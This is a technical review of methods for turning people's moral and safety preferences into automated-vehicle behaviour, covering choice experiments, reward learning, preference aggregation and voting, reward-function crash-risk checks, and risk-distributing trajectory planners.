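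The participants almost certainly did not want that. All of them said that a car should always take physical harm into account, and only 13% said the same of legality. Their choices conflict with their direct answers, and here the direct answers look more trustworthy. Many of the estimated coefficients were strongly correlated, which makes it hard to separate one attribute's effect from another's. Gros and colleagues later dropped or merged several levels for this reason. A developer who copied the original coefficients into a planner would have missed the problem unless she checked trade-offs like this one.

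Participants often described favouring the young as ethically problematic, but still favoured them in their choices. Some also doubted that they would give the same answers again.

### Judging ordinary traffic

Most of these experiments involve an unavoidable crash, but Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, used small incidents on everyday trips. In one, a parent is driving a child to school when the traffic light turns yellow. The researchers varied whether the parent was caring or abusive, whether the parent stopped or sped up to beat the red light, and whether the parent got the child to school on time or had a minor collision. 457 professional ethicists rated how acceptable the driver's conduct was on a scale from 1 to 10. About half read the stories and the others watched video clips.

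| Change in the story | Effect on rating, text | Effect on rating, video |
|---|---|---|
| Good character instead of bad | +1.06 | +3.72 |
| Obeying the traffic rule instead of breaking it | −1.37 | +1.66 |
| No collision instead of a collision | +1.97 | +0.13 |

Readers rated drivers who broke the law more favourably than those who obeyed it, while viewers preferred drivers who obeyed. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that readers may have seen the violations as minor or excusable, but say they have no compelling explanation. The reversal is more puzzling because, in *Morality on the road*, Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025) had given much the same written stories to 274 philosophers, who clearly preferred obedience. Developers should therefore be wary of using either set of written answers to decide how much weight to give legality.

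A second experiment showed 146 students 360-degree videos. Again, the driver's character mattered most, while obeying the rule and avoiding a collision each raised ratings by less than one point. The videos opened with striking acts of kindness or cruelty, such as violence towards a stray dog, so they probably exaggerated the importance of character. An automated car has no comparable backstory, though passengers and other drivers may see its acceleration and braking as aggressive or considerate.

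These studies identify what affects people's approval in ordinary traffic, and they found no reliable difference between people who favoured different moral theories. They do not quantify how much delay a planner should accept for more clearance. Pflanzer and colleagues also point out that their participants knew how each trip ended. People tend to judge an unlucky driver as more reckless than a lucky one who took the same risk, whereas a planner has to choose before anyone knows the outcome. Interviews, such as those Suryana and colleagues held about passing a cyclist, avoid the staged crash and bring out people's reasons, but they do not quantify such trade-offs either.

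### Comparing whole trajectories

A list of attributes leaves out anything people notice but cannot describe. Researchers can do without such a list by showing people two complete trajectories and asking which is better.

The standard model for such answers is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every trajectory a score *r* and assumes that:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

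This is the multinomial logit with two options. If 73% of people prefer A to B, A's score is one point higher than B's. If 73% also prefer B to C, the model predicts that 88% will prefer A to C. If the actual figure were 60%, a single score for each option would not describe these people's preferences, perhaps because they consider different things when comparing different pairs.

Scoring trajectories one by one is of little use to a car, which will never meet exactly the same situation again. Reward learning replaces the separate scores with a function that can score any trajectory. The function may be a weighted sum of measurable features, such as clearance, speed and jerk, or a neural network. Training adjusts it to maximise:

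the sum, over all comparisons, of log P(people prefer the trajectory they chose)

The planner then looks for trajectories with high scores. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues applied the idea to simulated driving. Because a single answer of "A" or "B" carries very little information, their software chose each new pair of trajectories so that the answer would rule out as many of the remaining candidate weights as possible.

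The main danger is that the planner's search may find a trajectory that is unlike any people compared and that the learned function wrongly gives a high score. Comparisons of normal driving are also unlikely to provide much information about crashes, because few of the pairs contain one.

### Driving models scored by human raters

Developers can also use human ratings to train and test end-to-end driving models, in which a single neural network turns camera images into a trajectory. They used to score such a model mainly by how closely its trajectory matched the human driver's. This method penalises a model for passing an obstacle on the left when the driver passed it safely on the right.

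The Waymo Open Dataset for End-to-End Driving, which Waymo released in 2025, contains 4,021 recorded driving segments, selected for rare and difficult situations such as construction zones. People rated several possible trajectories for a segment on a scale up to 10, and a model does well if its trajectory stays close to one that they rated highly.

Poutine, a model with three billion parameters, won Waymo's 2025 challenge on this dataset with an average score of 7.99. Its developers first trained it on recorded driving, then used reinforcement learning on fewer than 500 scenes with raters' scores. After the first stage, it scored 8.12 on a separate set of segments, nearly the same as the human drivers' recorded trajectories. This suggests that a few hundred rated scenes can help tune a model that already drives well, though they are unlikely to be enough to teach a model to drive.

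An average rating near 8 is weak evidence of safety, because one disastrous trajectory in every hundred would lower the average by at most 0.1. The test also compares planned paths with a recording, so other road users cannot react to the model. Each rating combines safety, legality, comfort and progress in one number. If a rater gives a trajectory 6, a developer cannot tell whether the car went too close to the cyclist or waited too long behind her. The cyclist also had no part in the scoring.

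### Stated choices and actual driving

Nearly all of this evidence consists of what people say a car should do. Awad and colleagues defended their method in 2020 by arguing that only stated preferences were available, because consumers could not yet buy the vehicles. That is less true now that driverless taxis carry paying passengers. Researchers can learn something about preferences for comfort and punctuality from passengers' repeat bookings, but nothing about what a cyclist outside the car would accept.

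Driving simulators come closer to real behaviour. Cecchini and colleagues describe a virtual-reality study in which people steered along a two-lane road and had to choose which obstacle to hit. Like the Moral Machine's visitors, they tended to spare humans over animals, larger groups over individuals and the young over the old. Another team found no significant difference in such life-and-death choices between text, video and virtual reality. This suggests that the gap between stated and simulated choices may be small for these dilemmas, although nobody in a simulator can get hurt. The reversal over traffic rules shows that the same cannot be assumed for everyday driving.

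Recorded traffic, such as the drone footage that Sarkar and colleagues analysed, shows what drivers do when the danger is real. It also includes their haste, habits and mistakes, which they may not want a machine to copy. A driver's considered answer to a question is a better guide for deciding who should bear a risk, provided the question let her reject attributes she thinks are irrelevant. Her actual driving is more useful for predicting how she will respond when an automated car pulls out in front of her.

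## Checking the preference model before it is used

Developers can check a preference model before any car uses it. They can test whether it predicts answers it was not fitted to, and examine whether it hides disagreement and how it combines conflicting views. They can then work out how much crash risk it implies and which decisions depend on weights that nobody knows precisely.

### Predicting held-out answers

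Cross-validation tests whether a model that fits one set of answers well also predicts new ones. In the five-fold version, researchers split the answers into five parts, fit the model to four, predict the fifth, and repeat until they have predicted every part. Gros and colleagues did this for their ethical goal function, the logit model of Dutch students' choices. The model correctly predicted 63.8% of the held-out answers, with a range of 57.5% to 66.6% across the five parts.

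The test left out the 3.4% of answers in which people chose neither action, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. With about 2,000 answers remaining, chance cannot explain a result 14 points above 50%. The variation between the parts is not a major concern, since each contained only about 400 answers.

However, the test was easier than what a planner has to do. Everyone answered most of the same 30 tasks, so if the researchers split the answers at random, they had already fitted the model to other people's answers to the same tasks. A stricter test would hold out whole tasks, because a car will mostly encounter situations that no survey included.

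People also contradict themselves, which limits how well any model can do. Suppose each person has a settled preference on a question and reports it with probability *q*, and her slips are independent. She gives the same answer twice if she reports her preference both times or slips both times, so her repeat rate is:

r = q² + (1 − q)², which gives q = (1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2

If people repeat an answer 80% of the time, *q* is (1 + √0.6)/2, or about 89%. Even a model that captured everyone's settled preferences perfectly would therefore predict only about 89% of answers correctly. This ceiling would be 82% with a repeat rate of 70%, and 95% with a repeat rate of 90%. With a ceiling of 89%, the goal function's score is a little over a third of the way from guessing to the best possible score.

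The real ceiling for that experiment is unknown because Gros and colleagues included a repeated question but don't report how often people gave the same answer twice. They report that people switched between the first and second option from one task to the next 56% of the time, and they take this as a sign of engagement. Someone choosing by coin toss would switch 50% of the time, so the switching rate is poor evidence of consistency.

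### Asking the same question again

The best evidence on how often people repeat their answers comes from kidney allocation rather than driving. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. They repeated six of the comparisons in up to ten sessions over two weeks, changing the order of the patients and their features to make the comparisons harder to recognise. In the larger of their two experiments, with 52 people, answers to the easy comparisons hardly ever changed. On the three controversial ones, people gave their own more common answer 86% to 88% of the time.

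That percentage is not a repeat rate, because someone who picks patient A nine times in ten gives matching answers on only 82% of pairs of occasions (0.9² + 0.1²). Allowing for differences between people, the results for the controversial comparisons correspond to a repeat rate of roughly 80%, the same as in the calculation above.

Results for trolley-type dilemmas are similar. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) had 288 people rate the same six dilemmas twice, about a week apart, on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not". The second rating was on the opposite side of the midpoint in 14% of cases, with a range of 8% to 20% across dilemmas.

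The assumption that slips are independent is doubtful, though. Boerstler and colleagues found that people took longer over answers that went against their usual choice, and that they changed their minds more often when their estimated weights gave the two patients similar scores. These inconsistencies look like close calls rather than careless mistakes. A wrong prediction on a close call also matters less. If a person only slightly prefers that the car wait behind a cyclist, passing goes only slightly against her wishes. Accuracy counts that error the same as overriding a strong preference, so developers should also check how strong the preferences were on the questions the model got wrong.

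Some people may not have a settled preference. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the kidney experiment with 404 people over three to five sessions. Some came to rely on fewer features over time, while others kept changing the importance they gave to each. The models' error rates were 5 to 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and estimated weights were both unstable than for stable people, and they tended to rise with time since training. The researchers ask whether a system should follow the earlier preference or the later one. The later one deserves priority if the change came from reflection, but not if it came from fatigue. A record of choices cannot distinguish the two, but asking people for their reasons might.

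Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017), in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, had people drive a virtual car and choose which of two obstacles to hit. According to Pipa's (2017) summary of the study, in *ECEM 2017*, severe time pressure made their choices less consistent. This favours fitting a model to considered answers over copying split-second reactions.

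### When the average describes nobody

Suppose half the public thinks an automated car should cross a double yellow line to pass a slow cyclist when the road is empty, and half thinks it should stay behind the cyclist. In a logit model, crossing has a coefficient of +2 for the first group, who choose it 88% of the time, and −2 for the second, who choose it 12% of the time. A single model fitted to both groups has a coefficient of zero. It predicts that each person will choose crossing 50% of the time, and a planner using it would treat crossing the line as neither good nor bad, although both groups have a clear preference.

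Even the Dutch students disagreed a good deal. Gros and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when everybody agrees and 0 when agreement is no better than chance, and obtained 0.29. If both options were about equally popular overall, two students picked at random agreed on a task roughly 65% of the time. A model that makes the same prediction for everyone could then be right at most 77% of the time, and perhaps only 65%, depending on how the disagreement was spread over the tasks. Given that limit, 63.8% is a respectable result. Adding attributes could improve it by at most 13 points, and any further improvement would require modelling the differences between people.

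Fitting a separate model to each person seldom works, because each person answers too few questions. A latent-class model instead assumes a small number of groups, each with its own weights, and estimates the weights and the groups' sizes together. Nobody has to say which group she belongs to. The probability that a randomly chosen person picks option *i* is:

P(i) = Σ (share of group t) × (probability that a member of group t picks i)

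A few answers are often enough to tell which group someone belongs to. In the yellow-line example, members of the first group are 7.4 times as likely to choose to cross as members of the second. After one such choice, the probability that the person belongs to the first group is 88%, and after three in a row it is 99.8%.

Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021), in *Computer Says I Don't Know*, propose using these groups to make decisions. They argue that a car has no time to consult a model of every citizen, while a single average profile may lose minority views. Their system scores each action by adding up its utility for each group, weighted by the group's share of the population. Latent classes are very useful for finding disagreements, but they do not settle them, and this score is still an average. If each group's utility is a weighted sum, the result is the same as averaging the groups'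 weights first, and crossing the yellow line still scores zero. A group that answers more consistently also has larger coefficients, so it gets more influence than its size warrants.

A hierarchical Bayesian model suits people who differ by degree and do not fall into camps. It assumes that each person's weights come from a bell curve around the group's average, and it estimates the curve and the individuals together. The fewer answers a person has given, the more the model relies on the group. Suppose the group would on average accept 20 seconds of delay to spare a cyclist a one-in-a-million chance of injury, with a standard deviation of 5 seconds between people. One person's answers suggest 40 seconds, with a standard error of 10. Weighting each figure by one over its variance gives:

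(20/5² + 40/10²) / (1/5² + 1/10²) = 24 seconds

If she answered 16 times as many questions, her standard error would fall to 2.5 and the estimate would rise to 36 seconds.

*Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments* (Sivill, 2019) applied such a model to the choices of about 200 people in a virtual-reality driving study. The model predicted 82% of held-out choices, more than either a model without the group level or one that weighted every feature equally. This result does not show that the model is better than the Dutch goal function, because the questions were different and Sivill predicted each person's choices from that same person's earlier ones.

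The results also depended on the assumed bell curve. Accuracy improved when Sivill allowed people to differ more widely from the group. If people fall into two opposed camps, a single bell curve peaks between them, where there is nobody, and people who answered few questions get estimates close to that peak.

### Putting it to a vote

If people disagree, a developer still has to give the car one policy. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, suggest an automated vote in four steps:

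1. Ask many people to compare pairs of outcomes.
2. Fit a model of each person's preferences.
3. Merge these into one model of the whole population.
4. When the car meets a dilemma, use the merged model to predict how people would vote on the options, and take the winner.

The voting system was built from 18.25 million answers that 1.3 million people gave on the Moral Machine website, an average of 14 each. The car would use a vote to decide only after all technical ways of avoiding the dilemma, and any legal rules for resolving it, had failed.

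Voting rules can produce different winners from the same votes, but Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, for the standard statistical models they consider, the option with the highest typical utility in the merged model wins or ties under all the common rules. This makes the choice of rule less contentious and the vote fast to compute. However, the theorem applies after the third step, when the merged model already treats disagreement as random variation around a shared scale, so most of the politically contentious choices are made during merging.

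How researchers describe the options also matters. Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023) used Moral Machine answers to simulate votes between six ethical principles in *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, and concluded that the outcome depends heavily on how the principles are formulated. One principle was to save as many years of life as possible. They assumed that children are 10, older people are 60 and everyone lives to 85, so saving one child and saving three older people both save 75 years. If they had assumed that older people are 65, the principle would favour saving the child.

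Averaging poses a more serious problem for minorities. Noothigattu and colleagues merge people's models by averaging their weights, and Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analysed the effect of this on a population with two internally united groups. They represent each group's weights as a vector of length one. The fraction of random pairs of options on which the groups disagree is the angle between their vectors divided by 180°.

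Suppose the minority is 30% of the population and the arrows are at right angles. The averaged arrow has 0.7 of the majority's and 0.3 of the minority's, which puts it 23° from the majority's arrow. The minority then wins 23/90 of the disputes, or 26%. The same calculation for other angles gives:

| Angle between the groups | Pairs in dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
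| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |

The minority always gets less than its 30% share, and its share is smallest when it disagrees most with the majority. If both groups exaggerate their views to shift the average, the majority wins every dispute in any stable outcome with fixed strategies.

It isn't obvious that a minority should win in proportion to its size. If 30% of people wanted cars to spare men before women, they should never win. But the objection is serious when the minority bears the risk. Suppose one respondent in ten cycles regularly and the rest mostly drive. Averaging their weights could give cyclists less room than nearly all cyclists want, even though cyclists' lives are at risk and drivers would lose only time.

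Feffer and colleagues discuss using the weights of one randomly chosen person each time. This would give each group proportional influence and remove the reason to exaggerate, but it would also make the car's behaviour hard for other road users to predict. Feffer and colleagues are more hopeful about having the affected groups deliberate. A fixed limit on the risk to any one group would protect cyclists more reliably than either approach, because it does not depend on how many cyclists vote.

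### The crash risk a model accepts

Many driving models are built without a survey. In reinforcement learning, software learns to drive by trial and error, usually in simulation, to maximize its total reward. The designer decides what earns or loses reward. A trip's utility is the sum of its rewards, so a reward function is also a preference model.

Knox and colleagues reviewed the reward functions in 19 papers on automated driving, ten of them in detail, and devised eight sanity checks. Two of these look for missing and redundant attributes. The others are:

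| Check | Fault | What the review found |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Rewards a style of driving, such as keeping to the lane centre, instead of a result | 13 of 19 papers used such rewards |
| Preference order | Ranks a plainly worse trip above a better one | 7 of 9 functions |
| Indifference point | Accepts too much risk | All 9 functions |
| Loopholes | Lets a car gain reward by driving badly, for instance in circles | No catastrophic cases |
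| Trial-and-error design | The designer adjusts the reward until the trained car drives well | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the reward or the task | 9 of 10 papers |

Knox and colleagues checked preference order by comparing a trip that ends in a crash halfway with leaving the car parked. Seven of the nine reward functions they could calculate gave the crashed trip the higher score, because the reward for half a trip's progress outweighed the crash penalty.

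The indifference point is a finer test. It is the crash probability at which driving and staying parked are equally good. Suppose a successful 10 km trip scores +10, a crash −990 and staying parked 0. If *p* is the probability of success, the two are equal when:

10p − 990(1 − p) = 0

This gives *p* = 0.99, or 99 successful trips for every crash. If crashes happen halfway through a trip on average, the car covers 99 × 10 + 5 = 995 km per crash. Driving is therefore worthwhile for any car that crashes less than once every 995 km, even though a penalty 99 times as large as the reward looks severe.

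None of the nine functions demanded safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for drunk American 16- and 17-year-olds. The strictest would accept crashes 2,000 times as often. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards do not apply.)

A mild crash penalty can be useful early in training, when the car crashes constantly and a severe penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues say that a designer can start with a small penalty and raise it as the driving improves, provided that the final value reflects the risk people would accept. The designer can find that value by starting from an acceptable crash rate and working back to the penalty. If people would accept no more than one crash per million kilometres, a crash would have to score about −1 million on the same 10 km trips, or about −10 million on 1 km trips with the same reward for success.

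Rewards published since 2025 show little sign of improvement. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives +100 for reaching the goal and −50 for a collision. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives +25 for arriving, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) gives +1 for reaching the goal and a penalty that varies between 1 and 4 for a collision at 10 metres per second. The indifference points below use only these rewards and omit smaller ones, such as those for speed and smoothness.

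| Reward function | Success | Crash | Crash risk per trip at the indifference point |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* | +100 | −50 | 67% |
| *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning*, hitting a vehicle | +25 | −10 | 71% |
| The same, hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | +25 | −15 | 63% |
| *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, highest penalty | +1 | −4 | 20% |

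The reward in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask and colleagues, 2026) is 0.25 for each waypoint, minus at most 2 for hitting another vehicle at 10 metres per second. On a route with more than 16 waypoints, a car that crashes halfway at that speed therefore scores higher than one that stays parked. Sisask and colleagues vary the penalty to fill the simulation with different kinds of driver, so some recklessness is intended. Safe reinforcement learning methods may also limit risk separately from the reward, which would make the finished car more cautious than these values suggest.

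Few designers seem to start from an acceptable level of risk. *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI* (2025) describes its collision penalty as "heuristically chosen". *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists, among the rewards in use, a small bonus for every time step without a collision, which a parked car could collect indefinitely.

Better rewards can reduce collisions. In *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025), a reward that takes more account of risk cut the collision rate in dense simulated traffic from about 62% to 39%. These half-dozen papers are not a systematic sample, and most describe research in simulation, where crashes hurt nobody. Developers should recalculate the collision penalty before using such a reward in a real car.

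### Which decisions depend on the weights

Every estimated weight has a margin of error. In a sensitivity analysis, the developer varies the weights within those margins and looks for decisions that change.

The earlier choice experiment about passing a cyclist used invented coefficients of −0.02 for each second of delay and −0.4 for each one-in-a-million chance of injuring her. Passing at once adds three in a million to her risk of injury, so the car should wait up to 60 seconds to avoid that added risk. If the delay coefficient could be anywhere from −0.015 to −0.025, and the risk coefficient anywhere from −0.3 to −0.5, the longest worthwhile wait is between 36 and 100 seconds.

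| Wait for a clear road | Decision |
|---|---|
| Under 36 seconds | Wait, with any weights in the range |
| 36 to 100 seconds | Depends on the weights |
| Over 100 seconds | Pass, with any weights in the range |

If most clear gaps appear within half a minute, the developer doesn't need to examine these two weights further. If many take a minute, it is worth asking people more questions about waits of that length.

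Combining the extremes of both ranges exaggerates the uncertainty, because both weights are unlikely to be that far off at once. A better method draws thousands of sets of weights from their joint distribution, including the correlations between the estimates, and counts how often each decision changes. In the Dutch high-harm model, harming someone who has lived part of a normal lifespan has a coefficient of −1.77, and harming someone who has lived very little of one has −1.30. Other things being equal, a vehicle following the model would therefore harm the younger person, which is odd given the students' general preference for sparing the young. The published significance levels imply standard errors of about 0.63 and 0.66. If the two errors were independent, the order would reverse in about 30% of draws. With the correlation of 0.82 that Gros and colleagues report, it reverses in about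 12%.

The odd ranking is thus fairly stable, and small errors in the weights probably don't explain it. The developer should look for a fault in the questions or in the form of the model.

The same method can test modelling choices that have no statistical margin of error, such as whether the utility function is additive or multiplicative, or where to set a rulebook's thresholds. It can also use the weights of each latent class in turn. If people who would cross the yellow line and people who would stay behind it both want 1.5 metres of clearance to the cyclist, the planner can use that clearance even though the two groups disagree about the line.

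## Distributing risk among road users when planning a trajectory

Once developers have checked a preference model, a planner can use it to choose trajectories. If the model only adds up everyone's risk, the planner ignores who bears it. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner whose cost function also depends on how the total risk is distributed among road users.

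### From candidate trajectories to a choice

The planner, which Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, describes in more detail, repeats four steps:

1. It generates candidate trajectories for the next two seconds by combining several sideways positions with several speeds.
2. For each candidate, it estimates the risk to every road user, including the people in the automated car, which engineers call the ego vehicle.
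3. It sets aside candidates that are physically impossible, lead to a predicted collision, or exceed a cap on risk.
4. It computes the cost of each remaining candidate, follows the cheapest for a tenth of a second, and starts again.

Risk is again collision probability multiplied by harm. A neural network predicts each road user's most likely path and a bell-shaped spread of positions around it. The planner calculates the collision probability from the overlap between that spread and the ego vehicle's outline.

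Harm is the probability of a serious injury, from 0 to 1. The planner reads it from injury curves like the earlier ones, fitted to US crash records, with separate curves for people in vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. These curves depend on how abruptly the crash changes a person's velocity, and therefore on mass:

velocity change of A = closing speed × mass of B / (mass of A + mass of B)

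If a 1.5-tonne car and a 15-tonne truck collide, the car undergoes ten elevenths of the closing speed and the truck only one eleventh.

A person's risk on a trajectory is the highest value of probability times harm at any moment. Adding up the values from every moment would count the same possible collision repeatedly. The drawback is that driving close beside a cyclist for two seconds scores no worse than for half a second.

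### A cost function with five principles

For acceptable candidates, the planner adds up costs for risk, journey time and comfort. The risk cost combines four principles, and the cap is the fifth:

risk cost = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

| Term | Principle | How to calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| J_B | Low total risk | Add up everyone's risk and divide by the number of road users |
| J_E | Equality | Average the difference in risk over all pairs of road users |
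| J_M | Protection of the worst off | Take the greatest harm anyone could suffer and raise it to the power γ |
| J_R | Responsibility | Multiply each person's risk by her responsibility *r*, from 0 to just under 1, and add up |

The exponent γ shrinks J_M, which ignores probability and would otherwise be much larger than the other terms. J_R reduces the weight on people who created the danger. The planner treats someone as responsible if the collision would happen outside the area they could reach while obeying traffic law. It also assigns motorised road users a small amount of responsibility for the danger their vehicles bring. Geisslinger and colleagues concede that software cannot easily distinguish a careless pedestrian from one running for her life.

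Here is the calculation for the earlier example of passing a cyclist. The car can pass slowly inside its lane, or pass faster and 40 centimetres farther left. The probabilities and harms are invented, and the probabilities are given in chances per million.

| Probability × harm = risk | Slow, close pass | Faster, wider pass |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Oncoming driver | 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 | 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 |
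| Passenger in the automated car | 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 | 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 |

Suppose the two car occupants each have a responsibility of 0.1 and the cyclist has none. With γ = 20 and equal weights, which can then be left out, the costs in millionths are:

| Term | Slow, close pass | Faster, wider pass |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Equality | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Worst off | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Responsibility | −0.02 | −0.16 |
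| Sum | 1.18 | 1.69 |

The planner chooses the slow pass because of the worst-off term, without which the faster pass would have a cost of only 0.74. This result is odd, since the term is meant to protect the most vulnerable person but brings the car closer to her and more than doubles her risk. This happens because the term depends on how badly she would be hurt in a collision, but not on how likely the collision is.

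The choice is also sensitive to small changes in estimated harm. If the harm model's estimate for the cyclist in the faster pass were 0.45 instead of 0.5, the worst-off term would fall from 0.95 to 0.12 and the planner would choose the faster pass.

The cap can override all of this. If no one's risk may exceed one in a million, the planner must reject the slow pass, because the cyclist's risk is 1.2 in a million. If every candidate trajectory exceeded the cap, the planner would ignore comfort and journey time and minimise the risk cost alone. In a simulation that Geisslinger describes, the planner overtook a slow scooter when there was no cap and stayed behind the scooter when the cap was one in ten million.

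The responsibility term has a flaw as printed. With three road users, J_B counts a third of the cyclist's risk. If her responsibility were 0.5, J_R would subtract half of her risk, so the two terms together would favour putting her in more danger. Geisslinger and colleagues gave both terms the same weight to prevent this, but J_R also needs to be divided by the number of road users. Geisslinger's dissertation acknowledges more generally that such a term could amount to punishing people.

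### Results from 2,000 scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues compared three planners on 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, an open collection of recorded and hand-made traffic scenes. The ethical planner gave its principles equal weights, the selfish planner minimised only the ego vehicle's risk, and the standard planner did not account for risk. The researchers looked at the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The ethical planner exposed other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to clearly less risk than the selfish one did, while the ego vehicle's risk was similar with both planners. The standard planner led to the highest risk for every group, including the ego vehicle.

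Geisslinger's dissertation repeats the comparison with weights from an online survey of 247 people, mostly young men and mostly German. Their average weights were 0.53 for total risk, 0.35 for the worst off and 0.12 for equality, though individuals differed widely. With these weights, the ego vehicle's average risk was 3.4 in 100,000, about 50% higher than the selfish planner's 2.3.

The actual collisions give weaker support. Over 2,000 scenarios, the ethical planner caused 0.51 units more harm to the ego vehicle than the selfish planner did, and 0.84 units less to everyone else, where one unit is the greatest possible harm to one person. The net reduction was a third of a unit, which a single collision could account for.

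| Planner | Total harm |
|---|---|
| Total risk only | 14.9 |
| Ethical, no cap | 15.2 |
| Ethical, cap of 1 in 10,000 | 13.3 |
| Ethical, cap of 1 in 100,000 | 12.0 |
| Ethical, cap of 1 in a million | 12.7 |

The cap reduced harm far more than the choice between ethical and selfish weights did, but it hardly changed how harm was split between groups. Of the planners without a cap, the one that minimised only total risk did the least harm, but pedestrians and cyclists fared worse under it than under a planner that used only the equality principle. Hölzer (2025) warns of this possibility in *Enter Technico*, arguing that fewer crashes overall can hide a shift of risk from vehicle occupants to vulnerable road users.

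The harm totals do not predict harm on real roads. Many of the scenes were deliberately dangerous, and the best planners in a 2023 competition on CommonRoad solved only 36% of the scenarios in one phase and 50% in the other. The other road users followed fixed paths whatever the ego vehicle did. A car that slowed down or stopped could be hit from behind by a driver who would have braked in reality, which may explain why harm was higher under the tightest cap than under the one before it. Because other road users could not react, the researchers also left the responsibility principle out of the tests.

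### The dispute over the principles

Each principle can recommend something absurd when it is the only one. Geisslinger illustrates this with three choices involving two people.

| Only principle | Option it chooses | Option it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 50% chance of harm 1.0 to one person, none to the other | 50% chance of harm 0.6 to each |
| Equality | Certain harm of 1.0 to both | 10% chance of harm 0.1 to one person, none to the other |
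| Worst off | Certain harm of 0.6 to one and 0.5 to the other | 50% chance of harm 1.0 to each |

He concludes that a planner needs all three, with weights to settle the conflicts. Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, they objected that it takes some principles out of context and that the principles directly oppose each other in some situations.

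Geisslinger and colleagues do not seem to have published a direct reply, but the dissertation defends the general approach on the grounds that philosophers seek consistent theories while engineers try to improve on what exists. It presents the planner as a first suggestion.

That is a fair answer to the objection about conflict. Safety and punctuality also conflict, but that is no reason for a planner to consider only one of them. However, the weights in a weighted sum need to be justified, and Geisslinger himself describes an average of survey answers as a compromise, not a consensus.

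The complaint about context is harder to answer. The worst-off principle comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who applied it to the basic institutions of a society, where the worst off are the people with the poorest prospects in life. In the planner, the worst off is whoever would be hurt most in a collision, however unlikely that collision is. The cyclist example shows that this difference can change which trajectory the planner chooses. A term that minimised the highest individual *risk* would stay closer to the idea of protecting the cyclist, and would favour the faster pass, where the highest risk is 0.8 instead of 1.2.

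### Risk from each road user's side

Tolksdorf and colleagues make a different criticism, arguing that a collision between two road users can carry a different risk for each of them. The severity may differ, as when a car hits a cyclist, and so may each party's uncertainty about what the other will do. For example, an automated car overtaking through a driver's blind spot may predict both vehicles' paths exactly, while the driver is unaware of the car. Cutting in front of her is then low-risk according to the car's predictions, but it would alarm her.

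Their claim that Geisslinger and colleagues account for neither difference is only half right. The planner's harm model distinguishes between heavy and light vehicles and between protected and unprotected people, but it does not estimate how well other people can predict the ego vehicle.

Tolksdorf and colleagues' planner calculates two risks for each pair of road users that includes the ego vehicle. From these it can form three costs, each added up over the planning period:

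- egoistic cost = the average risk to the ego vehicle from each other road user
- altruistic cost = the average risk to each other road user from the ego vehicle
- collective cost = (egoistic cost + altruistic cost) / 2

The planner minimises one of these together with deviations from its intended path and speed. The researchers ran it on 683 CommonRoad scenarios, of which 547 were at T-junctions, 71 were at lane merges and 65 were recorded on the US 101 freeway. They tested low, moderate and high levels of other road users' uncertainty about the ego vehicle. The egoistic planner ignores that uncertainty, so it needed only one of the seven runs for each scenario.

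Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective one increased the ego vehicle's risk cost by 7.5% to 8.7% and reduced the risk cost for each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. In one left turn across traffic, the egoistic car went first, while the collective car stopped to let another vehicle pass. In a merge, the collective car took a narrow gap when others could predict its motion well and slowed down for a larger gap when they could not.

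The purely altruistic planner did worst overall. It put the ego vehicle at much greater risk without reliably making others much safer than the collective planner did. At the T-junctions, the altruistic car was on average even closer to the nearest vehicle than the egoistic one was. This may be partly because the altruistic car waited in front of traffic that never yields.

A planner can be expected to lower a cost that it is designed to minimise. The more useful finding is that the ego vehicle gave up little in return. At the T-junctions, it travelled almost as far under the collective cost as under the egoistic one, about 52 metres in each case. However, the changes in risk are calculated and do not measure injuries, and several features of the simulation limit what can be concluded from them.

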